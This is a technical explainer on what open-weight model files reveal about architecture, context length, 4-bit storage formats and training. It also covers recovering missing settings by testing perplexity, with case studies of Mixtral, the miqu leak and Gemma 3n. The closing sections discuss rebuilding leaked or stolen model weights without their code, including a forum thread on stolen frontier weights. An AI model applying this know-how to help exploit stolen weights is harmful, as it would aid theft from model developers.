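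### Kimi K3's unused RoPE field

K3's files make it look as if the MLA layers use RoPE. SemiAnalysis lists a config field named `qk_rope_head_dim` with a value of 64. The tensors match this value, since 64 of the compression matrix's 576 rows produce the part of the key that all heads share.

vLLM's documentation for DeepSeek-V3, which does use RoPE, divides each head's query and key into a 128-wide part without it and a 64-wide part with it. DeepSeek needed the split because of MLA's shortcut of multiplying the query by part of the expansion matrix instead of expanding the whole cache. If the expanded keys were rotated, a different rotation would come between the query and that matrix for every distance, and a single multiplication would no longer be enough. A separate 64-wide piece can be rotated without affecting the rest.

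Another field in K3's config, `mla_use_nope`, is set to true, which turns the rotation off. Moonshot's published code for Kimi Linear, the smaller model that K3 is based on, splits off the 64 numbers, names them `q_rot` and `k_rot`, and joins them back on without rotating them. It also reads a RoPE base from the config but never uses it.

The 64 numbers still affect K3's output because they take part in the comparison of queries and keys like the other 128, so deleting them would damage the model. At two bytes per number in 24 layers, they also take up 3.2 gigabytes of cache at K3's maximum length. Moonshot may have kept them so that software written for DeepSeek's MLA would work with few changes.

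Someone with K3's tensors but not its config would probably assume that the model uses RoPE, since every shape matches a design that does. A reader who saw only the first config field would assume the same. The name of the field that gives K3's maximum length, `max_position_embeddings`, is also misleading, because the model has no position embeddings.

### What the settings reveal about training

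The 4,096 in gpt-oss's config suggests that OpenAI did most of the pretraining on texts, or pieces of text, of up to 4,096 tokens. The model card mentions YaRN and the final length, but not this number or a schedule of training lengths. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's config has an original length of 65,536 and a factor of 16, which multiply to 1,048,576. The original length suggests that DeepSeek was already training on texts much longer than 4,096 tokens before the final extension.

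These settings can't show how much long text a developer used, where it came from, or how many stages the extension took. Moonshot's report on K3's predecessor, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes training on sequences of 4,096 tokens, then on another 60 billion tokens in sequences of about 32,000, and then using YaRN to reach 128,000. According to DeepSeek's report, V3 also started at 4,096 and used YaRN, but DeepSeek then trained it on sequences of 32,000 and then 128,000 tokens. Despite this difference, both configs record an original length of 4,096 and a YaRN factor, and neither records the stages in between.

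K3's config reveals even less, because a model without RoPE has no frequencies to adjust and its software doesn't need the original length. The fields that SemiAnalysis lists include only the final length, 1,048,576 tokens. Moonshot's technical report, which Rots followed in building his version, gives the stages as 8,000, 64,000, 256,000 and then 1 million tokens. The training data is not known, and NVIDIA's catalogue entry for K3 lists the size of the text data and how Moonshot collected it as "Undisclosed".

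### Stated length and usable length

The maximum length in a config is a setting that anyone can change. GPT-2 can't go beyond its table of 1,024 positions, but a program can calculate RoPE angles for any position, so a model that uses RoPE will still run with a larger number, though its output may get much worse.

Developers' own files sometimes contain several length limits for the same model. DeepSeek-V3.2's config has a maximum of 163,840 tokens, which is 40 times the original 4,096 and more than the 128,000 that DeepSeek describes training the model to handle. The same config contains a `max_seq_len` of 16,384, which appears to be a default from DeepSeek's sample program. In *An infinitty max input tokenizer token length* on Hugging Face, kdduha asked why gpt-oss-120b's tokenizer settings file allows texts of practically unlimited length when the model's limit is 131,072 tokens. The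 likely reason is that the software fills in a huge placeholder when a developer doesn't set a value.

A model may not use all of a long text equally well, even if its developer trained it at its full stated length. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reviews some of the evidence. In one experiment, researchers extended two versions of a model beyond their training length, one with gates on the attention output and one without. At 128,000 tokens, the gated version scored 58.8 and the ungated version 31.7 on RULER, a set of tests that involve finding facts planted in long texts, although both could accept the same amount of text. Other studies in the review found that models recall facts from the beginning and end of a text better than facts from the middle.

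Rizwan and colleagues point out that Moonshot's report on K3 gives benchmark scores for the million-token window but no measurements of how the model distributes its attention across that window. Their own experiments can't provide these measurements either, because they used models with about a million parameters. At that size, gating didn't have the effect that earlier researchers had found in a 15-billion-parameter model.

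K3's published score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, was 90.4 when it could use the full million tokens. It scored 91.2 when software condensed the earlier material each time the text reached 300,000 tokens, according to SemiAnalysis. The difference is too small to show that the longer window hurts, and many of the questions may not need that much text, but the other 700,000 tokens gave K3 no measurable advantage on this test. The evidence of a decline is clearer for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose accuracy in the retrieval test described earlier drops sharply between 256,000 tokens and the million that its config allows.

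## What low-precision storage formats reveal

gpt-oss-120b would take up 234 gigabytes if all its weights were stored as 16-bit numbers. OpenAI's files total 65 gigabytes because they store the expert weights in about 4 bits each. The data types and shapes in a checkpoint's header are usually enough to work out which format a developer chose, and for which parts of the model. The files rarely show whether the developer also trained the model in that format.

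### Floating-point numbers and block scales

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a fraction. The exponent sets the rough size, and the fraction fills in the digits:

value = ± 2^(exponent − bias) × (1 + fraction)

The bias is a constant subtracted from the stored exponent so that the format can represent numbers smaller than 1. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for language models, has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits, and its bias is 127. It stores 0.15625, which is 1.25 × 2⁻³, with a stored exponent of 124 and a fraction of 0.25. FP32 has the same number of exponent bits but 23 fraction bits.

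Smaller formats lose range and precision. E4M3, a common kind of FP8, has 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits. E2M1, the usual kind of FP4, has 2 exponent bits and 1 fraction bit, so it can represent eight absolute values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. INT4 has no exponent and stores whole numbers from −8 to 7.

Most weights in a large model are much smaller than 0.25, so plain E2M1 would round them to zero. Developers therefore divide the weights into blocks and store a scale for each block. When software reads a weight, it multiplies the stored number by the block's scale.

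| Format | Each number | Scales | Bits per number, including scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 exponent bits, 7 fraction bits | None | 16 |
| FP8 in DeepSeek's models | E4M3 | One for each block of 128 × 128 | Just over 8 |
| MXFP8 | FP8 | One 8-bit power of two for every 32 numbers | 8.25 |
| INT4, in a common layout | Whole number | One 16-bit scale for every 32 numbers | 4.5 |
| NVFP4 | E2M1 | One FP8 scale for every 16 numbers, and one for the whole tensor | 4.5 |
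| MXFP4 | E2M1 | One 8-bit power of two for every 32 numbers | 4.25 |

The MX formats belong to an open standard from the Open Compute Project, an industry group, while NVFP4 comes from NVIDIA. The MX formats' power-of-two scales take little computation to apply because, as *QATFactory* (2026) notes, the software only has to shift the exponent. NVFP4's scales take more space but fit the numbers more closely.

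### Rounding a block by hand

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, give the conversion as two steps, where 6 is the largest size that E2M1 can hold:

scale = max |xᵢ| / 6

stored value = scale × round(xᵢ / scale)

In MXFP4, the scale must also be a power of two. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.090. Dividing by 6 gives 0.015, and the nearest power of two is 1/64, or 0.015625. Four of the block's weights would then change as follows:

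| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Nearest E2M1 value | Weight after rounding | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.090 | 5.76 | 6 | 0.0938 | 0.0038 |
| −0.041 | −2.62 | −3 | −0.0469 | 0.0059 |
| 0.020 | 1.28 | 1.5 | 0.0234 | 0.0034 |
| 0.003 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0.0030 |

The second weight is off by 14 percent, and the last one has been rounded to zero. An unusually large number in the block would cause larger errors. If the block also contained 0.72, the scale would rise to 1/8, and the four weights would become 0.0625, −0.0625, 0 and 0. In NVFP4, an outlier affects 15 other numbers instead of 31.

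### How the format shows in the header

In Hugging Face's version of gpt-oss-120b, the experts' first matrices in each layer form a tensor of 128 × 5,760 × 90 × 16 bytes, accompanied by a second tensor of 128 × 5,760 × 90 bytes. Each byte of the first tensor holds two 4-bit numbers, so 16 bytes hold 32 numbers, and 90 × 32 = 2,880, the hidden size. The second tensor has one byte for every 32 numbers, which matches MXFP4's use of a one-byte scale for each block of 32.

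Other 4-bit formats leave different patterns. An NVFP4 file has one FP8 scale for every 8 packed bytes and one 32-bit scale for each tensor. INT4 files often pack eight numbers into a 32-bit integer and store the scales in 16 bits.

Kimi K3's config specifies the format, which SemiAnalysis lists as `mxfp4-pack-quantized`, with 4 bits and a group size of 32. The config also lists parts that Moonshot left at higher precision, including attention, the shared experts, the dense layer's feed-forward block, the output matrix and the image encoder. Someone without the config could identify these parts from the header, because their tensors have a 16-bit type and no scales beside them.

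A 3,072 × 3,584 expert matrix in K3 takes up 3,072 × 1,792 bytes because each byte holds two numbers. Readers who don't adjust for this packing would undercount the model's parameters by nearly half. Automatic labels can also be wrong. Hugging Face tags Moonshot's repository "8-bit precision", probably because the packed tensors consist of bytes. A GGUF copy, also on Hugging Face, has a 4-bit label, although the conversion only rearranged the bytes and its expert weights are exactly the same as Moonshot's.

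K3's exceptions may simply reflect how little space converting them would save. The experts hold 98 percent of its parameters, so storing everything else in MXFP4 too would shrink the files by only about 5 percent. Exceptions may also show which parts a developer considered sensitive. Wang and colleagues, for example, left routers out of their 4-bit training because small errors can change which experts process a token.

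A model can also use low precision for numbers it computes as it runs. The checkpoint doesn't contain these numbers, so its header doesn't record their format. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the indexer that picks out earlier tokens stores and multiplies its queries and keys in FP4. DeepSeek also reduced the resulting scores from FP32 to BF16, which doubled the speed of the selection step while it still selected 99.7 percent of the same entries.

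### Checking file sizes

The size of a checkpoint provides a check on the format. OpenAI gives 60.8 GiB for gpt-oss-120b, where one GiB is 2³⁰ bytes, or about 1.07 gigabytes. The weights in the experts' matrices take 4.25 bits each, and the other 2.17 billion parameters, including the experts' biases, take 16:

114,661,785,600 × 4.25 / 8 = 60,914,073,600 bytes

2,167,371,072 × 16 / 8 = 4,334,742,144 bytes

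The sum is 65,248,815,744 bytes, or 60.8 GiB. With NVFP4 experts, it would be 64.1 GiB. The same calculation for gpt-oss-20b gives 12.8 GiB, which also matches OpenAI's figure.

K3 has 2.723 trillion routed-expert weights. The rest of the model has about 57.2 billion parameters, including the embedding matrix and the image encoder:

2,722,740,830,208 × 4.25 / 8 ≈ 1.446 terabytes

57,200,000,000 × 16 / 8 ≈ 0.114 terabytes

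The total is 1.56 terabytes, which matches the size Willison (2026) gives in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* for Moonshot's release on Hugging Face. If the experts were stored in NVFP4, the total would be 1.65 terabytes. This check needs a precise parameter count, because the advertised 2.8 trillion would give 1.60 terabytes.

Serving software provides a separate check on the 16-bit part. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) puts the attention weights at around 61 gigabytes for the KDA layers and 11 for the MLA layers. At two bytes per parameter, the total of 72 gigabytes corresponds to about 36 billion parameters, which agrees with the count from the tensor shapes.

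### The format used in serving

A server can run a model at a different precision from the one in its files. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W4A8 means 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations. LMSYS first ran K3's experts as W4A16, and the model generated 44 tokens per second for a single request. After several other improvements, LMSYS switched the same checkpoint to W4A8 with routines from NVIDIA and shortened the routing step, which together raised the speed from 65 to 71 tokens per second.

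Operators can also convert the weights to another format. AMD tested two alternatives to W4A16, the native format of Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model. One kept 4-bit weights and used 8-bit activations. The other used FP8 for both, which roughly doubled the memory for the weights but let AMD use FP8 routines it had already optimized. The format of K2.5's published files therefore doesn't show which format a particular provider is running.

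### The format used in training

Moonshot's technical report says that the company rounded K3's expert weights to MXFP4 throughout post-training, which means supervised fine-tuning on example answers followed by reinforcement learning. A reader posted this passage in a Hugging Face discussion after someone asked when a BF16 version would come out and another reader replied that there wasn't one, because K3 was "natively trained in MXFP4". The passage doesn't say that Moonshot pretrained the model in MXFP4.

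This method is quantization-aware training, or QAT. The model computes its output with rounded weights, so training can adjust to the rounding errors. The optimizer updates a more precise master copy, because rounding would erase small updates made directly to the rounded weights. Suppose a master weight is 0.041 and its block's scale is 1/64. The model uses the rounded value, 0.0469. If each training step lowers the master weight by 0.0005, the rounded value doesn't change for three steps. On the fourth step, the master weight reaches 0.0390 and the rounded value drops to 0.0313.

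Rounding also interferes with computing the gradient, which the optimizer uses to determine which way to move each weight. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the calculated effect on the loss is zero. The standard solution, the straight-through estimator, ignores the rounding and applies the gradient for the rounded weight to the master weight.

DeepSeek also applied QAT to V4's experts during post-training. Its software rounds FP32 master weights to MXFP4, then expands them to FP8 for the arithmetic, which let DeepSeek reuse its existing FP8 training system. The expansion loses nothing as long as the scales within each 128 × 128 block don't differ too much, and DeepSeek checked that its weights meet this condition. The ranges of the two formats imply that the largest scale in a block can be up to 16,384 times the smallest.

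Reinforcement learning gives developers another reason to use QAT. *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports that generating sample answers accounts for most of the cost, so developers benefit from using fast 4-bit weights for that step. If the training software then scored those answers with unrounded weights, it would assign them slightly different probabilities than the model that generated them. InfiX-V1's developers followed gpt-oss in quantizing only the routed experts, and used QAT from supervised fine-tuning onward, as Moonshot did.

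Other developers use low precision starting in pretraining. NVIDIA pretrained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, as described in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), and later used the format for its Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra models. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a more cautious use of MXFP8 for the expert layers, which also halved the communication overhead of sending tokens to experts on other chips. Even these runs usually keep some numbers at high precision. For example, the training system in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) multiplies expert matrices in MXFP8 but keeps the main weights and optimizer state in FP32.

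The simplest option is to convert a model after training. For example, someone made *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* by converting the experts in a copy of K3 to INT4 after Moonshot released the model.

| Method | When the rounding starts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low-precision pretraining | During pretraining | Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra in NVFP4 |
| Quantization-aware training | After pretraining | gpt-oss, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 in MXFP4 |
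| Conversion after training | When training is over | The INT4 copy of K3 |

### What a file can show about training

All of these methods can produce 4-bit checkpoints with the same data types, shapes and scales. A config that names MXFP4 specifies how to unpack the weights, and it would look the same if Moonshot had trained K3 entirely in BF16 and converted it afterward. We know that Moonshot used QAT only from its own account.

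A 16-bit file doesn't prove 16-bit training either. NVIDIA evaluated its NVFP4-trained models in BF16, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), and could save them in that format too. The values in a 16-bit file sometimes reveal earlier rounding. A block of 32 numbers that came from MXFP4 has at most 15 different values, in fixed ratios to one another, and this pattern survives conversion to BF16. But the pattern shows only that someone rounded the weights at some point, possibly after training. It may be absent if training rounded the weights only temporarily and the developer saved the master copy.

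If a developer publishes both BF16 and 4-bit files for a model, a reader can round the BF16 weights to 4 bits and compare the result with the published 4-bit weights. An exact match would suggest that the developer simply rounded the weights. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because the developer might have trained the model further or used a conversion method that adjusts some weights to compensate for errors in others.

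Statistical patterns in the weights are weak evidence of the number format used in training. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA describes a pattern in the model's early expert layers, where some channels (rows or columns of a matrix) had unusually small weights. NVFP4 training seemed a likely cause because, in a test on a smaller model with 1 trillion tokens, it produced about three times as many zero-valued corrections to the weights as BF16 training did. But NVIDIA found a similar pattern in a released model it had trained in BF16 on 25 trillion tokens. Long training can evidently produce the pattern without 4-bit arithmetic, so the pattern alone does not show that a model was trained in NVFP4.

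Others can still train a 4-bit model further without the master copy. LMSYS left K3's MXFP4 weights unchanged and trained small additional matrices in BF16. In 12 hours, the model went from solving 13 problems to solving 23 on a 30-problem mathematics competition, with answers limited to 4,096 tokens. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* describes a DeepSeek-V4-Flash run that generated answers in FP8 and trained in BF16, although the model's released experts are in FP4.

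### Accuracy at 4 bits

Recent results suggest that careful 4-bit methods cost little accuracy, though not always none. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares BF16 and NVFP4 versions of the same model:

| Benchmark | BF16 score | NVFP4 score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 76.5 | 75.4 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 32.7 | 31.5 |
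| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 24.4 | 22.1 |
| GDPval (professional work) | 17.2 | 19.1 |

The 4-bit version scored about a tenth lower on Terminal-Bench but higher on GDPval. Rounding is unlikely to make a model better at professional work, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. A reader who saw only one of the benchmarks could conclude that 4 bits helped, hurt or made no difference.

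InfoQ (2025) reports that quantization tends to degrade models that write long chains of reasoning, and that Moonshot used QAT to address this in its earlier Kimi K2 Thinking model. Each token a model generates becomes part of its input for the next, so small errors have more chances to affect a long answer.

The usual measure for pretraining is the loss. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that when NVIDIA switched parts of the run to BF16, the training loss differed by less than 0.4 percent on average. Training became unstable at one point, but switching every tensor to BF16 didn't fix it, which suggests that the 4-bit format, NVFP4, wasn't the cause. The result doesn't show that 4 bits are enough for a whole model, because NVIDIA had kept the last 16 of the 108 layers, the embeddings, the attention projections and several other parts at higher precision.

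NVIDIA also compared the two FP4 formats and found that MXFP4 needed more training tokens than NVFP4 to reach a similar loss. NVIDIA has an interest in promoting NVFP4, its own format, but the result is consistent with the formats' different block sizes and scales.

### What the format suggests about hardware

A storage format gives some idea of which chips a developer had in mind. NVFP4 points to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which has circuits for it. MXFP4 is less specific, because chips from several manufacturers support the MX standard. Moonshot said in its announcement that it chose MXFP4 weights and MXFP8 activations "for broad hardware compatibility".

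The storage format is weak evidence of which chips a developer used for training. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on NVIDIA's H100s, which have no FP4 circuits. It says it used MXFP4 to save memory, so that the larger model fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. DeepSeek notes that existing hardware multiplies FP4 weights by FP8 activations at the same peak speed as FP8 by FP8, and that future chips could in theory make it a third more efficient. For now, storing V4's experts in FP4 mainly saves memory and time spent reading the weights.

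Someone who copied the format would still need kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic on a particular chip. One of the fast kernels that LMSYS adapted for DeepSeek-V4 works only on Blackwell chips and requires the expert weights to be arranged differently from usual. The checkpoint contains neither the kernel nor the rearrangement.

### Keeping 4-bit training stable

A copier who wanted to train in MXFP4 would need methods for controlling the errors. Wang and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker AMD, pretrained a model with gpt-oss-20b's architecture from random weights, and combined several methods:

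- **Square blocks.** Training multiplies by each weight matrix and also by its transpose, the same matrix with rows and columns swapped. Blocks that run along a row would give the two multiplications different rounded weights, so the team used blocks of 32 × 32. *KOSMOS* (2026) describes the alternative for MXFP8, which is to round the precise weights twice, once in each direction.
- **Hadamard transforms.** Before rounding some of the numbers, the software mixes the values in each block to spread out the outliers. A simple version turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). It applies the same mixing to both sides of a multiplication, so the effects cancel out.
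- **Stochastic rounding.** Ordinary rounding always turns 0.2 into 0. The software instead rounds it up to 0.5 with a probability of 40 percent and down to 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.2. The team used this for the gradients, the numbers that tell the optimizer how to change the weights.
- **De-oscillation.** A weight near the boundary between two rounded values can keep jumping back and forth while its master copy barely moves. Every 200 steps, the software finds these weights and sets the master copy to the current rounded value.

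The loss was 3.3283 in BF16 and 3.3418 in MXFP4 with the first three methods. Adding de-oscillation lowered the MXFP4 loss to 3.3350, closing about half the gap. It also cut the extra steps needed to reach a target loss from 20 percent to 5 percent. The comparison covers only about 2 billion tokens, while commercial models train on trillions, and oscillation tends to do more harm late in training. The team also simulated the 4-bit arithmetic on chips without FP4 support, so the experiment measured accuracy but not speed.

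The methods a model needs depend on its format and the rest of its design. *ReQAT* (2026) traces much of the difficulty in MXFP4 training to outliers that the SwiGLU activation function produces just before the last matrix of a feed-forward block. Mixing the values in each block brought the loss close to that of a version with this matrix left unquantized. The mixing wasn't necessary with NVFP4. K3 uses SiTU, which may limit large activations, so results from SwiGLU models may not carry over to it.

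Wang and colleagues also tried clipping outliers, adding scales for larger groups of blocks, and replacing the straight-through estimator with a smoother approximation. Each method made individual matrix multiplications more accurate, but none improved the full training run.

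## What the files leave out, and how missing settings are recovered

Someone who has all of a model's tensors and their names, but neither the config nor the code, can't load them with standard software. Hugging Face's Transformers library, for example, builds an empty network from the config before it reads any weights. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) notes that this step often fails if the config is missing or inconsistent, however good the weights are. Loading the tensors would require writing a new config and, for an unfamiliar design, a new program.

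Even part of the config would help. Ajibode and colleagues trained software to fill in missing information about models from the tags on their Hugging Face pages and the names of their config fields, without the fields' values. It identified the type of model correctly 97.7 percent of the time.

### What the shapes settle

Tensor shapes fix some settings, narrow others to a short list, and leave the rest open. For gpt-oss-120b, the settings divide like this:

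| Effect of the shapes | Settings | Options left |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Hidden size, vocabulary size, number and width of attention heads, experts per layer, expert width | One |
| Narrowed | Order of queries, keys and values in a joined matrix | Six, if each fills one block of rows |
| Narrowed | Experts selected per token | 1 to 128 |
| Absent | RoPE base, window length, constants in the activation function | No fixed list |

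The joined query, key and value matrix in OpenAI's original layout has 5,120 rows. The attention output matrix takes 4,096 numbers as input. A reader who assumes a standard design can therefore assign 4,096 of the rows to queries and split the other 1,024 equally between keys and values, but the shapes don't show which rows belong to each.

A program may run without an error even when a setting is missing. *llama hparams*, the file where llama.cpp declares a model's settings, defaults to no sliding window. A program that relies on this default can run a windowed model with full attention in every layer and give no warning.

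Some omissions are also hard to notice in the output. Google's Gemma 3n passes each final score z through 30 × tanh(z/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. A program without this step would still rank the next tokens in the same order but would give them the wrong probabilities.

### Counting the heads in gpt-oss

The query and key matrices alone don't fix the number of heads in gpt-oss-120b. The head width must divide both 4,096 and 512, their numbers of rows, which leaves several plausible readings:

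| Head width | Query heads | Key-value heads |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 128 | 16 |
| 64 | 64 | 8 |
| 128 | 32 | 4 |
| 256 | 16 | 2 |

All four rows have the same parameter count, the same cache size and eight query heads for each key-value head. The vector of attention sinks has 64 entries, one per query head, so only the second row fits.

Without that vector, a program set to a width of 128 would run but produce wrong results. It would merge neighboring heads in pairs and compute a single set of attention weights for each pair. It would also match half of the 64 query heads with the wrong keys. For example, the first eight query heads should all use the first key head, but after merging, the second query head would use the second key head.

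Many models have no sinks. In some of them, a query-key normalization vector gives the head width instead, but in others none of the shapes do. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude had to work out from a small language model's weights what language the model was trained on. The model's vectors were 384 numbers long, which fits six heads of 64, three of 128 or twelve of 32. The prompt told Claude that there were six heads and gave it the attention formula. The rules prohibited running the network, so Claude couldn't have found the head count by trial.

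### Testing a guess

Someone who is free to run the model can try each option on ordinary text. For each token that actually came next, they look up the probability pᵢ that the model gave it, and then calculate the average loss over N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln(pᵢ)

Random guessing among gpt-oss's 201,088 tokens would give a loss of ln(201,088), or 12.2. The correct setting should give the lowest loss, because training adjusted the weights to work with it. Many people instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

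*Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat* (Nexesenex, 2024) reports results of this kind for two models with about 70 billion parameters, the leaked model miqu and Meta's programming model CodeLlama 70B. Both were compressed to roughly 3 bits per weight. The table shows their perplexity on 512-token passages at different RoPE base values.

| RoPE base | Miqu | CodeLlama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.34 | 6.57 |
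| 50,000 | 4.88 | 6.82 |
| 100,000 | 4.78 | 7.11 |
| 500,000 | 4.66 | 8.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.65 | 9.79 |

Miqu does best at the base in its file, 1,000,000. CodeLlama 70B does best at 10,000, although Nexesenex gives its stated base as 1,000,000. CodeLlama's perplexity also jumped from 5.6 on passages of 4,096 tokens to 153.6 on passages of 6,144, which is consistent with training on shorter texts with a low base. Five quick tests were enough to show that the stated value was probably wrong.

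The test hardly distinguishes miqu's two highest bases, but longer passages would. Lowering the base from 1,000,000 to 500,000 changes the angle of a middle pair in a 128-wide head by 12 degrees over 512 tokens and by 194 degrees over 8,192.

Perplexity also depends on the test text. With the base unchanged, miqu's perplexity fell from 4.65 to 4.31 on a longer portion of the same text. That drop is over 30 times the difference in perplexity between the two highest bases, so a tester has to use identical text for every option.

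A high loss doesn't prove that a setting is wrong. NVIDIA compared the weights of a converted gpt-oss-120b checkpoint bit for bit with a reference copy, then fine-tuned the model on example conversations. The loss began at 6.75 and fell to 0.75 within 100 steps. The high starting value may only mean that the examples differed from the kind of conversation OpenAI had trained the model on.

### Where trial and error gets hard

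If ten settings are unknown and each has four options, testing them one at a time takes 40 runs. Testing every combination would take 4¹⁰ runs, or about a million. Testing one at a time works only if a correct choice lowers the loss while other settings are still wrong. When two errors each turn the output into nonsense, fixing one may make no visible difference.

This happens even to developers who have the config and someone else's working code. In 2025, llama.cpp's developers adapted their program to run xAI's Grok-2 model. The change log, llama.cpp's *model : add grok-2 support*, has an entry marked "unsure if sequence is right", followed by a correction to the expert layers marked "still not working". A later entry fixes an embedding scale that the program had applied twice.

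The llama.cpp log for adding Meta's Llama 4, *llama : Support llama 4 text-only*, includes the entries "try this" and "fix order". Llama 4 multiplies a token's vector by the router's weight before the expert processes it, while most models multiply the expert's output. The tensors don't show this difference. If the weight is 0.5 and a SwiGLU expert would otherwise multiply SiLU(2) by 2, scaling the output gives 1.76, but scaling the input gives 0.73.

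People porting a model can compare the values their code computes with those from the original program, layer by layer, until they find where they differ. Someone with only the weights can't do this, although access to the same model through its paid service would give them some outputs to compare.

An unknown operation is much harder to recover than an unknown constant, because a tester can adjust a constant gradually in whichever direction lowers the loss. Someone who found Kimi K3's KDA tensors without having heard of KDA would have to think of the update rule before any test could confirm it.

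*Hyper-Representations* (2021) trained one neural network to predict facts about others, including the activation function and the optimizer, from their weights. This method needs example networks whose settings are already known, so it wouldn't help with an operation that only one company uses.

### Mixtral 8x7B

On December 8, 2023, Mistral AI posted a link to an 87-gigabyte torrent with no explanation (Willison, 2023, *Mixtral of experts*). The torrent held the weights of a new model, Mixtral 8x7B, and a short parameter file. The file gave the main dimensions and the number of experts, 8, of which the model uses 2 per token. It didn't give the RoPE base, and the release included no code.

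According to Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, the researcher Andrej Karpathy worked out from the model's metadata the following weekend that the feed-forward blocks were 3.5 times as wide as the hidden size and that four query heads shared each key-value head. Lambert put the total at about 52 billion parameters, while Mistral's figure was 46.7 billion. The size of the download already pointed to the lower number, since 46.7 billion parameters at two bytes each take up 87 GiB.

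Outsiders had the model running within days, partly because Mistral had already published code for an earlier model, Mistral 7B. *mixtral inference* reused most of that code. Dmytro Dzhulgakov wrote another early implementation, which the group DiscoResearch credits with helping it find a working setup for Hugging Face's software. DiscoResearch's *mixtral-7b-8expert* reports a score of 71.7 percent on MMLU, where guessing would give 25 percent. Lambert says someone had fine-tuned the model within two days, before official code was available. Mistral AI's official announcement, *Mixtral of experts* (2023), came out on Monday, December 11.

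Code that produced sensible text could still contain mistakes. In llama.cpp's *llama : add Mixtral support*, the entry "first working version" comes just before a fix to how the program weighted the experts. The log doesn't describe the mistake, but one possibility is applying softmax to the wrong set of experts, since softmax over the selected experts and softmax over all of them use the same tensors. If the router's scores are 2, 1 and six zeros, softmax over the two selected experts gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, while softmax over all eight gives them 0.46 and 0.17.

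A later entry in the log sets the RoPE base to 1,000,000, while many earlier models used 10,000. In the miqu test, using 10,000 instead of 1,000,000 raised perplexity by 15 percent, which would make a model worse but not obviously broken.

### The miqu leak

On January 28, 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. An early version of the page, miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*, has one 25.5-gigabyte GGUF file and a 477-byte note. Because a GGUF file includes the settings and the model had the same architecture as Meta's Llama models, existing programs could run it immediately. According to PromptLayer's *miqu-1-70b*, the model uses Mistral's prompt format and a context of 32,000 tokens, and users shouldn't change its RoPE settings.

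The leaker had posted only compressed versions. By January 30, another user had expanded one of them to 16 bits and rearranged it for PyTorch (*miqu-1-70b-sf*, 2024). That user noted that an earlier conversion had rotated some of the shapes wrongly. The expanded version was easier to train further, but expanding it couldn't restore the precision lost in compression.

People couldn't tell from the files where the model came from. Some guessed that its name stood for "Mistral quantized", and others suspected that Mistral had leaked it deliberately. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, explained its origin within days. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* quotes him as saying that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes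 an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4. Anyone who downloaded it had that performance and the full architecture, but not the data Mistral had used to improve on Llama 2.

### Gemma 3n

Google released a preview of Gemma 3n, a model for phones, in May 2025. SourcePulse's *reverse-engineering-gemma-3n* summarizes an attempt by a developer called antimatter15 to take it apart. The download was a zip archive of components compiled for TFLite, Google's software for running models on small devices. It had no ordinary tensor files or readable code, so the order of operations was available only as low-level instructions. The developer read these with a parsing library and used Claude and Google's Gemini to interpret them and draft equivalent PyTorch code.

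The analysis found that the embedding and output matrices were identical. It also identified Per-Layer Embeddings, a set of extra token vectors for each layer that a phone can load from storage when needed, which halves the memory required. Google's *Announcing Gemma 3n preview* had already named this feature and said that the next version of Gemini Nano would use the same architecture.

Another finding was a component called LAuReL, which replaces one large matrix with two narrow ones. The developer estimated that this cut parameters and computation about 16-fold. Google's later config confirms the estimate, with a hidden size of 2,048 and a narrow side of 64. The two matrices together have 2 × 2,048 × 64 = 262,144 numbers, a sixteenth of the 2,048 × 2,048 in a single full matrix.

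The rest was less successful. The developer thought the image component was probably MobileNetV4, but Google's *Introducing Gemma 3n* identifies it as MobileNet-v5. Google also lists MatFormer and AltUp as new components, and neither is among the findings SourcePulse lists. The draft code wasn't ready to run, and the developer asked others to help finish it. Google published the full model the following month, which made the effort mostly unnecessary.

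### How much are weights worth without code?

In *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, someone asks whether thieves could rebuild an unreleased frontier model from its weights alone, or would end up with an inferior version. One participant replies that trying the standard activation functions wouldn't take long, but that a frontier model has too many tensors for pure brute force. They add that language models tolerate errors surprisingly well, so even the wrong function might work.

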